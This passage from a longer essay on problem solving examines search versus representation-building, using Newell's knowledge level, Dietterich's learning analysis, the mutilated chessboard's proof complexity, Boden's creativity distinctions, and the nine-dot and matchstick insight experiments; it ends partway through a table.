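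This argument settles the question for all numbers at once, while the table would go on forever. But the argument isn't in the closure, which contains only numbers. A system that could only double and subtract would never establish that 3 is unreachable. Similarly, the closure of the moves in the three-disk Tower of Hanoi contains 27 arrangements, but not the proof that seven moves are the minimum. A closure's contents depend on the kind of thing the operators work on, which someone has to choose first.

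### The rules of chess and the best move

The idea that a system knows its whole closure is most plausible when the items are statements and the operators are rules of inference. Valid rules derive only truths from truths, so everything in the *deductive closure* of a set of true statements is also true. Other closures can include falsehoods. For example, anyone who knows the alphabet can in principle write down every fact by adding one letter at a time, but the closure of "add a letter" also contains every falsehood.

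In chess, the rules determine the best moves in every position. If the rules also stop games from going on forever, one could in principle label every final position as a win, a loss or a draw and then work backward. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and otherwise it is a draw. The best moves keep the best available result. But there are already 197,281 possible sequences after two moves by each side, and the full calculation is far out of reach, so someone who has just learned the rules usually plays badly.

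In *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell (1980) set out a theory in which an ideal player who has been told the rules of a game knows the best move. Engineers already described computers at several levels, from electronic devices and circuits up to programs, which Newell called the symbol level. Above these he proposed the *knowledge level*, at which a system is an agent with goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. The only law governing its behaviour is the *principle of rationality*, under which an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

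People predict each other's behaviour like this all the time. Someone who says "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars" needs no theory of how the mechanic's brain works. Newell accordingly defined knowledge by what it does, as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality.

Newell defined knowledge as everything an agent could generate when needed, rather than as something stored. A player looking at a chess position might ask whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on. An observer can't say in advance where such questions end, so no finite list could hold all the answers, and the player has to generate them as they are needed. Under this definition, if an observer describes an agent's knowledge by a set of logical statements, the agent knows everything that follows from them.

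*Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) states this as an axiom called knowledge closure, which says that an agent that knows some facts also knows all their deductive consequences. Dietterich's example is a monkey in a room with a chair and some bananas hanging from the ceiling. The monkey knows that it can push the chair, climb on it and grasp the bananas from there. To predict that it will do these things in order, an observer has to assume that it also knows what they achieve together, as the axiom implies. This seems harmless for the monkey, but the same axiom implies that an ideal chess player knows the outcome of every possible game.

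### Learning that only saves time

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, compared several kinds of program to find out what it means for a program to learn if Newell is right about knowledge.

LEX learned to solve integrals. It started with the standard operators of calculus and tried them without guidance. It then analysed its solutions and learned when each operator was worth using, which made it faster. But LEX could have solved the same problems from the start, given enough time and memory, so its knowledge in Newell's sense never changed. Dietterich called this *symbol-level learning*.

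A deductive database can gain knowledge from its users. If a user enters that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, the program can deduce that Socrates is mortal, but no amount of computing will let it deduce whether Homer is. Once the user adds that Homer is a man, it can deduce that Homer is mortal too. Dietterich counted this as *knowledge-level learning*, because the program's closure, the set of facts it can deduce, has grown.

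Programs that generalise from examples also learn at the knowledge level, but less predictably. *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich's later rewriting of the 1986 paper, gives the example of a program called ID3. After seeing one small red square labelled "pretty", ID3 classifies everything as pretty. After also seeing a large black square labelled "ugly", it classifies red things as pretty and black things as ugly, though size would have separated the two examples just as well. Neither rule follows from the examples, so an observer can't predict ID3's choice from its knowledge alone. The observer also has to know that ID3 represents its rules as decision trees and prefers small ones.

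Storing a solution that the system has already found is the same kind of learning as LEX's, because it doesn't expand what the operators can reach. Suppose a new rule does in one step what a series of old operators did in several steps. Any set closed under the old operators already contains the result of each step in the series, including the last, so the new rule adds nothing to the closure.

In the number example, getting from 8 to 7 takes three steps, by way of 5 and 10. Together they turn any number *x* into 2*x* − 9. If the system stores this as a new operator for numbers from 5 upward, 7 appears in round 4 instead of round 6, but 3, 6 and 9 remain out of reach. Without the restriction to numbers from 5 upward, the new operator would turn 4 into −1, which the old operators could never produce. If the system dropped an old operator because the new one seemed good enough, its closure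 could shrink.

Soar's chunking, which Dietterich describes as a generalised form of caching, stores solutions for reuse. By itself, chunking only saves time. But if Soar also takes in facts from outside, chunking can help store them, and the combined system gains knowledge.

Two programs can be identical at the knowledge level and still differ enormously in speed. One way to sort ten numbers is to generate their possible orderings until one is ascending, which could mean trying all 3,628,800. Another is to repeatedly pick out the smallest remaining number, which takes 45 comparisons. Dietterich shows how to turn the first method into the second by building part of the test into the generator.

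Theorem 2.03, the hint that helped the Logic Theorist prove theorem 2.12, is a similar case. It follows from the axioms, so the closure axiom implies that the program already knew it before the experimenters added it.

Dietterich found it "very unsatisfying" that this implied a chess grandmaster who has studied for years would know no more than an ideal beginner who has read the rules. He proposed treating the grandmaster as two systems. One knows the rules and could in principle search through every game. The other uses stored patterns to recognise good and bad positions, and it gains knowledge as the grandmaster studies. LEX can be divided in the same way, since before training it had no basis for judging which operator to use.

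This works, but the answer then depends on where the observer draws the boundary. As Dietterich points out in the later version, if the boundary encloses the whole universe, nothing ever learns, because nothing comes in from outside. If it encloses a single memory unit, every change in what the unit stores counts as learning. The closure alone therefore can't show what a player has gained from study.

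The two versions also seem to disagree about a system that works alone. AM was a program that built mathematical concepts by altering and combining the ones it had, without any input. In 1986 Dietterich wrote that AM knew more when it finished than when it started. In the later version he measured knowledge by what a system would do with unlimited time and memory, and concluded that a deterministic system without input can't learn at the knowledge level. By that measure, if AM was deterministic, it knew all its concepts before it built any of them. Angerer's pairs would likewise have known every pattern of folds as soon as they understood the instructions, which is hard to accept of people who spent days on the task.

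### The objection and Newell's answer

Schneider and colleagues call it a "common misapprehension" that the closure of a system's operators, meaning everything they can reach, describes what the system "actively possesses" as knowledge. They think this mistake leads people to picture the problem space as ready-made and overlook the work of building it. They refer readers to an interview with Newell that Philip Agre published in 1993, but don't name anyone who makes the mistake.

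The triangle study illustrates the gap. Someone who can describe all six lines of a square with its diagonals has enough information to derive all eight triangles, and so knows them at the knowledge level. But the people in the study had to keep rebuilding their figure to find its triangles.

But the objection fails as a criticism of Newell, who asked in the address how his account could be right when no human can know everything that a set of axioms implies. He answered that the knowledge level is only an approximation, and often a poor one. It is good for predicting that people can find the way to their own bedroom, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of numbers, but bad for predicting what people know after only a short time studying new axioms. He also said that an agent can't generate all its encoded knowledge at any one moment. Generating it takes work at the symbol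 level, where search happens. Newell and Simon had made a similar allowance in 1976, when they defined intelligent action as appropriate behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity", a definition that Schneider and colleagues themselves quote.

Newell's division of work between the levels still has a problem. His slogan was "Representation = Knowledge + Access", where access means getting the knowledge into a usable form, which takes computation. On this view, two representations of the same knowledge can differ only in how easily the agent can use it. This fits the imagined triangles fairly well. It doesn't fit the sequence A, B, C, D, BA, BB, because no continuation follows from the items given. The number system, the loop and the pyramid all fit them. As with ID3, what people come to believe when they continue the sequence depends on how they represent the examples.

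This is a better argument for the construction account than the one originally given. The deductive closure in the triangle example includes more than people can readily see, but in the letter example it contains no answer, and the representation helps determine what the solver learns. Dietterich had noticed the same dependence in machines. He wrote that "a great deal of vocabulary engineering takes place behind the scenes" in programs that learn from examples, and he wondered whether the engineers chose the vocabulary because they already knew the right answer.

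### Implicit and explicit belief

The same problem arises in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. In its standard models, an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every possible world compatible with what the agent knows. If *p* and "*p* implies *q*" are both true in all those worlds, so is *q*. The agent therefore knows every consequence of what it knows, along with every truth of logic. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. Dietterich adopted the possible-worlds definition because it describes an agent's knowledge without referring to the symbols the agent uses to store it, but the definition leads to the same closure as his axiom.

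Newell acknowledged that others had disagreed with this conclusion. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, a founder of epistemic logic, and the AI researcher Robert Moore had both insisted that someone can know *P* and know that *P* implies *Q* without knowing *Q*.

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a way to keep both ideas. An agent's explicit beliefs are the ones it actually holds, and its implicit beliefs are everything that must be true if the explicit ones are. Only implicit belief is closed under logical consequence. A chess beginner explicitly believes the rules and implicitly believes that a certain move is best.

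Levesque made this precise by replacing possible worlds with "situations", which can leave a statement neither true nor false, or make it both. In a situation where *p* is both true and false, "*p* implies *q*" counts as true because *p* is false, even if *q* isn't true. An agent that allows for such a situation can explicitly believe *p* and "*p* implies *q*" but not *q*.

The distinction is useful, but this is a strange explanation of why a beginner misses a checkmate. The beginner hasn't worked out what happens after the move, and doesn't suspect that a bishop might both attack a square and not attack it. Levesque's explicit beliefs are also still closed under some inferences. An agent that explicitly believes each of a thousand statements also explicitly believes all of them joined by "and". His logic separates what an agent explicitly believes from what follows from those beliefs, but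 it doesn't measure the work of getting from one to the other, which is what the construction account is about.

### Which closure claim survives

The claim that a system knows every logical consequence of what it knows is too strong even for a program with unlimited time. Theorem 2.13, for example, follows from the Logic Theorist's axioms, but the program's operators could never reach it. Dietterich avoids this problem in the later version by counting only what the system's own processes would lead it to do with unlimited resources.

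That narrower closure is useful for showing what a system can't do. Newell gave the example of a chess program that can't avoid a tie because it doesn't know about repeated positions. This means no amount of processing by the program as it stands would produce the right move. If someone then rearranges the program and it does avoid the tie, that person has probably put some knowledge into it. A good way to test any claim that a system found a solution by itself is to ask where the new ability came from.

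The closure describes what a system has available only if it includes a limit on time and memory. With a limit of four rounds, the number system can reach 7 only after it stores the new rule. Under such a limit, the grandmaster's years of study and the hint that helped the Logic Theorist both count as gains. A similar question is whether reinforcement learning gives language models new solutions or only makes them better at finding solutions they could already produce.

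Another limit is that a stored rule can do harm even when it is correct. Dietterich describes how LEX2, the successor to LEX, could learn from the integral of 5*x* to move a constant factor outside the integral. Applying this rule to the integral of 0*x*² wastes effort, because the program could have replaced the expression with zero immediately.

Even the limited version is hard to apply to people, because nobody has a full list of a person's operators. A search theorist can always suppose that the operators are very basic and that their closure contained every idea the person might construct from the start. Similarly, the closure of a general-purpose programming language's instructions contains every program anyone could write in the language, so learning that a particular program belongs to it tells us almost nothing.

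*Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level* defends Newell's knowledge level by arguing that it leaves out details irrelevant to predicting behaviour, and concludes that whether the level is real depends on the context. That seems right. The level works well for a person adding a column of numbers, because the method is familiar and the steps are few. It works badly when a person has all the facts needed to solve a problem but describes the problem in a way that hides the solution.

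## The mutilated chessboard: solving a puzzle by describing it differently

The standard example of such a problem is the mutilated chessboard, the domino puzzle from Newell and Simon's Turing lecture. An 8 × 8 board with two opposite corners removed has 62 squares, so covering it would take 31 dominoes.

The philosopher Max Black published the puzzle in 1946. If Newell and Simon were right that finding a better description of the puzzle might be a search, a defender of the search account can accept nearly all of the construction account's claims about building representations and still call that building search.

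The colour proof works by counting squares. If the missing corners were white, 30 white and 32 black squares remain, but 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

The colours also explain why attempts to cover the board fail. After *k* dominoes, 32 − *k* black squares and 30 − *k* white squares are uncovered, so there are always two more black squares than white. Anyone who places 30 dominoes will have two black squares left, which the last domino can't cover because black squares are never next to each other.

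The computer scientist Shmuel Winograd found another proof, which describes the board by rows and columns instead of colours. The top row has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must reach down into the second row. That leaves an odd number of the second row's eight squares, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must also reach into the third row, and so on down the board. Seven odd numbers add up to an odd number of vertical dominoes. The same argument by columns gives an odd number of horizontal ones. The total is therefore even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes.

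Both proofs leave out nearly everything about where the dominoes go. Finding either one requires *re-representation*, which means replacing one description of a problem with another that uses different objects, properties or operators.

### How people come to see the colours

*In Search of Insight* (1990), by Craig Kaplan and Simon, studies how people find the colour proof. People usually start by laying dominoes, and some find it very hard to stop. One graduate student in chemical engineering worked on the puzzle for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a laboratory notebook without solving it. A program had to place 758,148 dominoes to rule out every possible arrangement, which is easy for a computer but hopeless for a person.

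Kaplan and Simon compared four versions of the board: a blank grid, one with alternating colours, one with the words "black" and "pink" printed on alternating squares, and one with "bread" and "butter". The experimenter gave people a hint when they seemed stuck. People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank grid. They needed one hint on average, while the blank-grid group needed 3.14. The other two groups fell in between.

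All four boards allow the same placements of dominoes, so the size of the space of coverings can't explain the difference. The boards differed in how easily people could notice that the squares come in two kinds. Real colours probably helped less than the words because chessboards always have colours, so solvers have little reason to think they matter. "Bread" and "butter" are odd things to print on a board, and they also suggest a pair.

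Kaplan and Simon concluded that people solve the puzzle by switching from searching through coverings to searching through representations of the problem. There are many possible representations too, so people need a way to narrow the search. Prominent features, hints and earlier knowledge all help, but Kaplan and Simon put most weight on a heuristic they called "notice invariants", which means looking for whatever stays the same across failed attempts. Someone who keeps ending up with two black squares uncovered may start to ask why, which brings them close to the proof.

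According to *What makes an insight problem?*, such accounts generally fail to explain insight, but this work is an exception. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* uses it to represent the "nothing special" view that insight problems are ordinary problems with huge or ill-defined search spaces.

The heuristic explains the coloured boards better than the blank one. On a blank grid, a solver can see that the last two squares never touch, but has to divide the squares into two kinds before noticing that those two are the same kind. In the bread-and-butter condition, the experimenters had already printed that division on the board. "Notice invariants" helps a solver choose among features they already represent, but it doesn't produce new ones.

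Earlier knowledge can also provide the feature. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess experts did better on this puzzle than other people but had a weaker "Aha!" experience. Chess players often think about the colour of squares because, for example, a bishop always stays on one colour. The experts had no advantage on a problem about eight coins, so they were probably not just better at puzzles. Kaplan and Simon's account predicts this result. The construction account does too, because it holds that solvers build their models from remembered parts.

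### Proofs that have to be long

The puzzle has also given mathematicians a way to measure how much a description matters. In *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* (1964), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, conjectured that the puzzle would be very difficult for theorem-proving programs. He pointed out that it is easy to state in formal logic, but the usual proof relies on counting, which is hard to translate into that logic.

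One way to state the puzzle is to list the 108 places where a domino could lie on the mutilated board and give each a variable that is true if a domino lies there. For every square, one statement requires at least one of the dominoes that could cover it, and others rule out any two of them together. This description doesn't use the squares' colours. If the statements contradict each other, no covering exists.

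A common way to find the contradiction is *resolution*, which has a single rule. It derives "A or B" from "A or *v*" and "B or not *v*", since *v* is either true or false. These statements are called *clauses*. The proof is complete when the program derives an empty clause, which no arrangement can satisfy.

Dantchev and Riis proved in *"Planar" tautologies, hard for Resolution* that on a board with 2*n* squares on each side, every resolution proof has size at least 2 to the power of some constant times *n*. Adding a fixed number of rows and columns therefore multiplies this lower bound by a fixed factor. Alekhnovich independently proved a weaker bound, with the square root of *n* in the exponent, in *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution* (2004).

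The proof by Dantchev and Riis treats resolution as a game. An Adversary falsely claims to have a complete covering. A Prover asks about one possible domino at a time until the answers contradict each other. The Prover may forget old answers to save memory.

The Adversary knows that the covering has a flaw but can keep moving it. At first the flaw could be anywhere on the board. Each answer can shrink the region of possible locations, but only by a limited factor, so at some point the region has shrunk but still covers a sizeable share of the board. The Prover then has to remember answers all along the region's long border. Because the Adversary partly randomises these answers, a Prover who must win every game needs a prepared move for exponentially many positions. A resolution proof needs a comparable number of clauses.

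This result limits the claim that insight is search with good selection. A heuristic can help a program avoid dead ends, but it can't find a short proof if none exists. On large boards, even a program that never made a wrong choice would have to write out an enormous proof.

The limit applies to resolution with this encoding, not to search in general. Other methods solve the puzzle easily. For example, a standard algorithm for pairing members of two groups quickly finds that 32 black squares and 30 white ones can't all have partners.

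Adding the colours to the encoding doesn't help resolution. Heule, Kiesl and Biere (2019) point out in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* that one can express the colours by keeping only some of the original clauses. It is enough to require at least one domino on each of the 32 black squares and at most one on each of the 30 white ones. Any proof from these clauses is also a proof from the full set, so it can't be shorter than the shortest proof from the full set.

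Cutting planes, a method that can add inequalities, refutes the same clauses with a short proof. Every domino covers exactly one square of each colour, so adding up the requirements for the black squares gives at least 32 dominoes, while adding up the limits for the white squares gives at most 30, a contradiction. The colours therefore shorten the proof only if the solver also has an operator for counting. People can already count, which may be why the colours alone seem to solve the puzzle.

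Paulson's *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board* uses Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs written with human guidance, to check that the puzzle is impossible. Most of the proof was straightforward, apart from some lemmas about the sizes of finite sets. A person, rather than Isabelle, chose the formalization, and Paulson called the exercise "an object lesson in choosing a good formalization".

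McCarthy later proposed, in *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999), that a solution is creative if it involves concepts absent from the statement of the problem and the general knowledge surrounding it. This definition doesn't depend on who found the solution or how hard it was to find. His example was the mutilated board. By this definition, whether the colour proof is creative depends on how someone states the puzzle. The proof introduces a new concept if the puzzle is stated as a list of 108 variables, but hardly does if it is stated as a board marked "bread" and "butter".

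### A short argument without colours

Heule and colleagues found another short proof with the help of a program. They work on SAT solvers, which look for values of variables that make a set of clauses true, or show that none exist. The 2018 SAT Competition had included mutilated boards with sides of 15 to 20 squares, and no solver solved the two largest within 5,000 seconds.

Their proof uses a system called PR, which is more permissive than resolution. It lets a program add a clause without deriving it from the others, as long as this can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. Mathematicians do something similar when they write "without loss of generality" and consider only one of several equivalent cases.

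Two horizontal dominoes, one directly above the other, fill a 2 × 2 block, and two vertical dominoes would fill the same block. Any complete covering that contained the horizontal pair would still be complete with the vertical pair in its place, so the program can forbid the horizontal pair without ruling out every covering. It can also forbid a horizontal domino directly above two vertical ones, because the horizontal domino could go underneath them instead.

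These exchanges can't go on forever, because each one either increases the number of vertical dominoes or moves a horizontal one down the board. Any complete covering could therefore be turned into one with neither pattern, so it is enough to show that no such covering exists. Forbidding both patterns removes so many arrangements that an ordinary SAT solver can quickly rule out the rest.

This method produced a proof for a 50 × 50 board in about a second. The proof took 91,665 steps, about twelve times as many as the 7,598 for a 20 × 20 board. The number of steps therefore grows roughly with the cube of the board's width, which is far slower than exponential growth. Heule and colleagues converted the proof into a more widely used format, and a formally verified checker then confirmed the result.

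Heule and colleagues found the argument by studying proofs from a modified version of the solver Lingeling. Lingeling was not particularly strong on this puzzle, but some of the clauses it derived were strikingly short, each ruling out only that two particular dominoes were both placed. The researchers worked out what these clauses meant on the board, saw that the same reasoning applied everywhere, and wrote a separate tool to list the clauses for every position. Another variant of the solver has generated proofs for large boards automatically.

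The program never used the colours, and Heule and colleagues regard that as an advantage. They argue that computers should solve such problems by finding their own short arguments instead of simulating human thinking.

Both people and the program contributed to this proof. People chose the variables and designed the PR system. The program's search found useful clauses within that system, and people recognised a general pattern in them. So a search can produce the material for a new way of thinking about a problem, which we would not expect if searching and constructing were strictly opposed. But the search also needed PR's more permissive rule. If resolution could derive each of the clauses that forbid the two patterns in a few steps, there would be a short resolution proof of the whole puzzle, and Dantchev and Riis showed that no such proof exists for large boards.

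### Exploring a space and transforming it

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden makes a similar distinction in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). She describes a "conceptual space" as a style of thinking, such as a style of painting or a theory of molecules, that is defined by rules. Exploratory creativity finds new things within the space, while transformational creativity changes one or more of the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

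Boden's example of transformation is the chemist Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring. As long as chemists assumed that all organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, they could not have reached a ring by exploring. Kekulé changed the rule from open strings to closed ones, which opened up the field of aromatic chemistry. *Difficulties with Boden's distinction* summarises exploration as search within existing spaces and transformation as the construction of new ones, which is very nearly the distinction between the two accounts of problem solving.

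Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, argued that transformation is exploration one level up. He began with a universe *U* containing every possible concept. A set of rules *R* defines which concepts belong to a particular space. Another set, *T*, describes how a given creator moves through *U*, and a third, *E*, determines which results are valuable. Boden had not separated *R* from *T*, but the distinction matters because two composers can work in the same style by different methods, and one may reach pieces the other never could.

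The rules in *R* and *T* are themselves expressions in some language, so a higher-level system can change them by moving from one set of expressions to another. This system has the same form as the one below it, with its own rules for which expressions are legal, how to move between them and which changes are valuable. In the simplest case, a change is valuable if it makes at least one new and valuable concept available. For the chessboard, the two levels might look like this.

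| | Laying dominoes | Choosing a description |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Partial coverings of the board | Sets of rules for describing the board |
| What is allowed (*R*) | Each domino lies on two free neighbouring squares | Each rule is a legal expression in the language |
| Method (*T*) | For example, start at the corners | For example, notice invariants |
| What counts as good (*E*) | Every square has a domino | The description leads to a solution |

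The framework describes one feature of the puzzle well: no complete covering exists, so the space of coverings contains nothing valuable. Wiggins calls this "conceptual uninspiration." A better method of laying dominoes can't help, and the solver has to change the space or the standard of success. People who solve the puzzle do both, by no longer looking at arrangements of dominoes and by trying to prove that a covering is impossible rather than to find one.

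The framework, though, proves less than it seems to about whether construction is really search. That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions that *U* already contains every concept and that every set of rules is already an expression in some language. If a space already contains all the possible results, reaching any of them is a movement through that space, whether Kekulé tried a million shapes or thought of the ring at once.

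The framework also counts a concept as reachable however many steps the method needs to produce it, as long as the number is finite. An exponentially long resolution proof is therefore as reachable as a short one. Like Newell's knowledge level, the framework ignores how long a solution takes, which is the difference that matters most in practice.

Wiggins also makes the more substantive claim that creators must in some sense be aware of their own rules to transform them, because they have to express those rules before they can search for alternatives. A program that only lays dominoes has no description of its own method and so can't revise it. It is less clear whether people need this kind of awareness, because the solvers of the letter sequence changed their models repeatedly, often without stating any rule.

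Boden replied that exploration leaves all the initial rules of the space unchanged, while transformation alters some of them. The distinction holds even if fixed higher-level rules produce the alteration. But she conceded that the boundary isn't clear-cut, because even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before. Someone has to judge in each case whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

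### Who supplies the space of descriptions?

According to the regress objection, if choosing a description is a search, it takes place in a space of possible descriptions that someone has to define. If defining that space is another search, it needs a further space, and so on without end. Wiggins asks what it would mean to apply his construction again at the higher level, but leaves the question for future work. He also admits that when a method can't reach anything valuable, there is no clear way to choose a better target automatically, except at random or with outside help, such as what he calls "the *deus ex machina* of user intervention".

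A search theorist can answer that the levels don't have to go on forever. A sufficiently general language can describe its own descriptions, so one language could serve at every level. People also come to the puzzle already able to notice colours, count things and see symmetries, and evolution and earlier learning can explain those abilities without another search during the puzzle. The construction account has to stop somewhere too. Its solver builds a model from remembered parts and isn't expected to construct every part on the spot. So the regress isn't a good reason to prefer construction.

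But stopping it this way creates another problem, because a language general enough to express every useful description also expresses a vast number of useless ones. Suppose a solver with a blank grid already knew that the answer lay in dividing the 62 squares into two kinds. There are 2⁶¹ ways to divide them, or about 2.3 billion billion, counting the one that leaves them all in one group. Trying these blindly would be far more work than trying the 758,148 placements needed to rule out every covering. Searching among descriptions instead of placements is therefore no easier unless something picks out good candidates.

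The solver can pick out the right division of the squares into two kinds with a single condition, that every possible domino covers one square of each kind. They can then label any square "black", label its neighbours "white", label those squares' neighbours "black", and continue until the board is full. The first label determines all the others, and the result is the chessboard pattern.

A search theorist could call this a search with one choice at each step, as Newell and Simon did with their algebra example. But it looks just as much like construction, and neither name explains how the solver thought of the condition, which is the hard part of the puzzle when the board is blank.

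The claim that re-representation is search at a higher level is empty if the higher space includes whatever the solver thinks of. Schneider and colleagues lost little by conceding that most of their ideas could be described as search. The claim becomes informative when someone specifies in advance the candidate descriptions, which ones a solver will try early, and how the solver can recognise a promising one before solving the problem. Kaplan and Simon did some of this when they correctly predicted that people would find the colour proof sooner if the two kinds of square were easier to notice.

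Altered versions of the puzzle could test the claim more strictly. Two corners on the same side of the board have different colours, and if they are removed, dominoes laid parallel to that side can cover the rest. A solver who has only memorised that mutilated chessboards can't be covered will get this wrong. Another version keeps a corner square but removes both its neighbours, which are the same colour, and two squares of the other colour elsewhere. This leaves 30 squares of each colour, but no domino can cover the stranded corner. A solver who only counts colours will miss the problem.

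Such versions would be particularly useful for testing language models, because the original puzzle and its solution may well be in their training text. A correct answer to the original could come from memory, from counting colours or from a new analysis of the board, and the altered versions help to distinguish between these.

Separating the two levels can also help us predict how hints will work. *Insight Problem Solving* (2012) defines insight problems as those that allow several representations, each with its own search space. If that is right, a solver could fail by using the wrong representation or by getting lost in the search space of the right one.

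*Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports a test of this idea on 168 people. In the problem, 16 sticks form five squares, and the solver has to move three sticks to make four squares of the same size. Some sticks in the original figure are sides of two squares. Four squares use all 16 sticks only if they share no sides, so the solver has to eliminate the shared sides.

Some people received a hint that narrowed their initial search, some received one that helped them change their representation of the problem, and some received both. Either hint alone made little difference, but together they raised the proportion of people who solved the problem. If the task were one large search that each hint made somewhat smaller, either hint should have helped noticeably by itself. The result suggests that a better description is sometimes not enough, because the solver may still have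 a difficult search to do.

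## The nine-dot problem: two explanations of why people get stuck

Solvers of Katona's problem needed both a better description and a narrower search. Psychologists have long disagreed about which matters more in a better-known puzzle, the nine-dot problem. It is a useful case because the two sides made incompatible predictions about it.

Nine dots form a square of three rows and three columns. The solver has to cross out all of them with four connected straight lines, without lifting the pen or retracing a line. Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*, put the usual success rate below 5 per cent after ten minutes. If the rows are a b c, d e f and g h i, one solution is:

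| Line | Path | New dots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From a down the left side, stopping one space below g | a, d, g |
| 2 | Diagonally up to the right, stopping one space to the right of c | h, f |
| 3 | Left along the top row, back to a | c, b |
| 4 | Diagonally down to i | e, i |

Two of the three turns are in empty space outside the square. If every line had to start and end on a dot, the puzzle would have no solution. Four lines of up to three dots each touch at most 12, and the three dots where lines join are counted twice, so reaching all nine would take four lines of three dots. The middle row and middle column can't be among them, because no other three-dot line ends where they end. That leaves the four sides and the two diagonals. Crossing out b, d, f and h would take all four sides, which miss the centre.

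There are at most 9 × 8⁴ = 36,864 ways to draw four lines from dot to dot, and none of them solves the puzzle. A person who searches only these cannot try them all in ten minutes.

### Lines that look good enough

In 2001 the psychologists James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed that people get stuck because the wrong lines seem to make enough progress. In their progress-monitoring theory, a solver divides the number of dots left by the number of lines left, and accepts a line that crosses out at least that many new dots. At the start, as *What makes an insight problem?* works out, this gives 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, so any line through three dots passes. Here is the same test for someone who draws a spiral inside the square:

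| Line | Dots left | Dots needed | New dots crossed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to c | 9 | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 | 3 |
| c to i | 6 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 | 2 |
| i to g | 4 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 2 |
| g to d | 2 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 1 |

Nothing goes wrong until the fourth line. Someone who plans only one line ahead can then start again from another corner, but the lines will cover the same numbers of dots as before.

The correct lines cross out three, two, two and two dots, so the first three do exactly as well as the spiral's first three. The test therefore gives people no reason to prefer either leaving the square or staying inside it. The theory needs the further assumption that people begin with the lines the drawing suggests, from dot to dot, and look further only when those lines stop making enough progress.

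If failure makes people look further, anything that brings failure sooner should help. MacGregor and colleagues tested this by drawing the first line for people. If people get stuck because they assume that lines must stay inside the square, a first line that extends outside it should help more than one that stays inside. But an inside line can expose the problem earlier. After a diagonal from i to a, for example, a solver can cross out b and c with the second line. Four dots then remain for two lines, and no line from c crosses out more than one of them, so the solver can run into trouble at the third line instead of the fourth. *Modelling insight*, by Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues, reports that the inside line led to more solutions than the outside line, which is hard to explain if people only need to learn that they may leave the square.

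The 2022 study tested the same idea on 136 people by giving some of them only three lines. Three are enough because the dots have width, so a slightly slanted line can cross a whole row. The lines form a long, narrow zigzag that turns far outside the square. This solution is stranger than the usual one, but each line must cross three new dots, and after the first line, no line drawn from dot to dot can do that. Of the 69 people who began with this version, 24 (35 per cent) solved it, compared with 9 of the 67 (13 per cent) who began with four lines.

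Everyone then saw the solution, waited half an hour and tried the other version. Experience with the three-line version raised success on the four-line version to 42 per cent, but experience with the four-line version didn't help with the three-line one. Ormerod and colleagues concluded that people find new ideas by comparing their own failed attempts, and that early failure gives them more chance to do so. They also considered that having three lines might encourage people to see three rows instead of a square, which would be a change of representation. They thought this unlikely because most attempts still stayed among the dots, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

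Ormerod's group also implemented the theory as a program in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture. When the program finds no dot-to-dot line that makes enough progress, it compares its best lines, picks out regularities such as the distance between dots, and extends a line by that distance. This is close to Kaplan and Simon's "notice invariants". In 50 runs the program solved the puzzle less than 5 per cent of the time, much like people, and it needed fewer runs with an inside first line than with an outside one.

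The program thus finds points that were not in its original problem space, but its designers had "hard-wired" the properties of the first description. *Modelling insight as a creative domain*, by Ormerod and Ross, describes a later version, PRODIGI, which has a ready-made library of properties to inspect, including line length and angle. The program discovers which property to vary, but only from among those that people put in the library.

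### Constraints and chunks

The rival explanation is representational change theory, which Stellan Ohlsson, Günther Knoblich and others developed. On this theory, past experience leads the solver to a description of the problem that excludes the solution, and choosing moves more cleverly won't help until that description changes. "Impasse" here means the ordinary experience of not knowing what to do next, a narrower meaning than it has in Soar.

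Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, studied two ways out of an impasse. In *constraint relaxation*, the solver drops an assumption about what is allowed. In *chunk decomposition*, the solver takes apart something they normally see as a single unit.

They used matchstick arithmetic, in which matchsticks spell out a false equation in Roman numerals and the solver must make it true by moving one stick. One example is III = III + III. No move of a stick from one number to another works, though that is the obvious thing to try. The solution is to lay the upright stick of the plus sign parallel to the other one, which gives III = III = III. To think of this, a solver has to stop assuming that the signs are fixed and that an equation must report the result of a calculation.

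Knoblich and colleagues predicted that an assumption would be harder to drop if it governed more of the equation. They also predicted that people would have trouble splitting symbols such as X, whose two sticks mean nothing separately, unlike the parts of VII. Twenty students had up to five minutes for each problem and later tried new problems of the same types.

| Example | Solution | What has to change | Median time at first | Median time later |
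|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numbers | 40 s | 33 s |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A number and a sign | 155 s | 38 s |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | A sign and the form of the equation | 300 s | 10 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | The X, which becomes a V | 140 s | 42 s |

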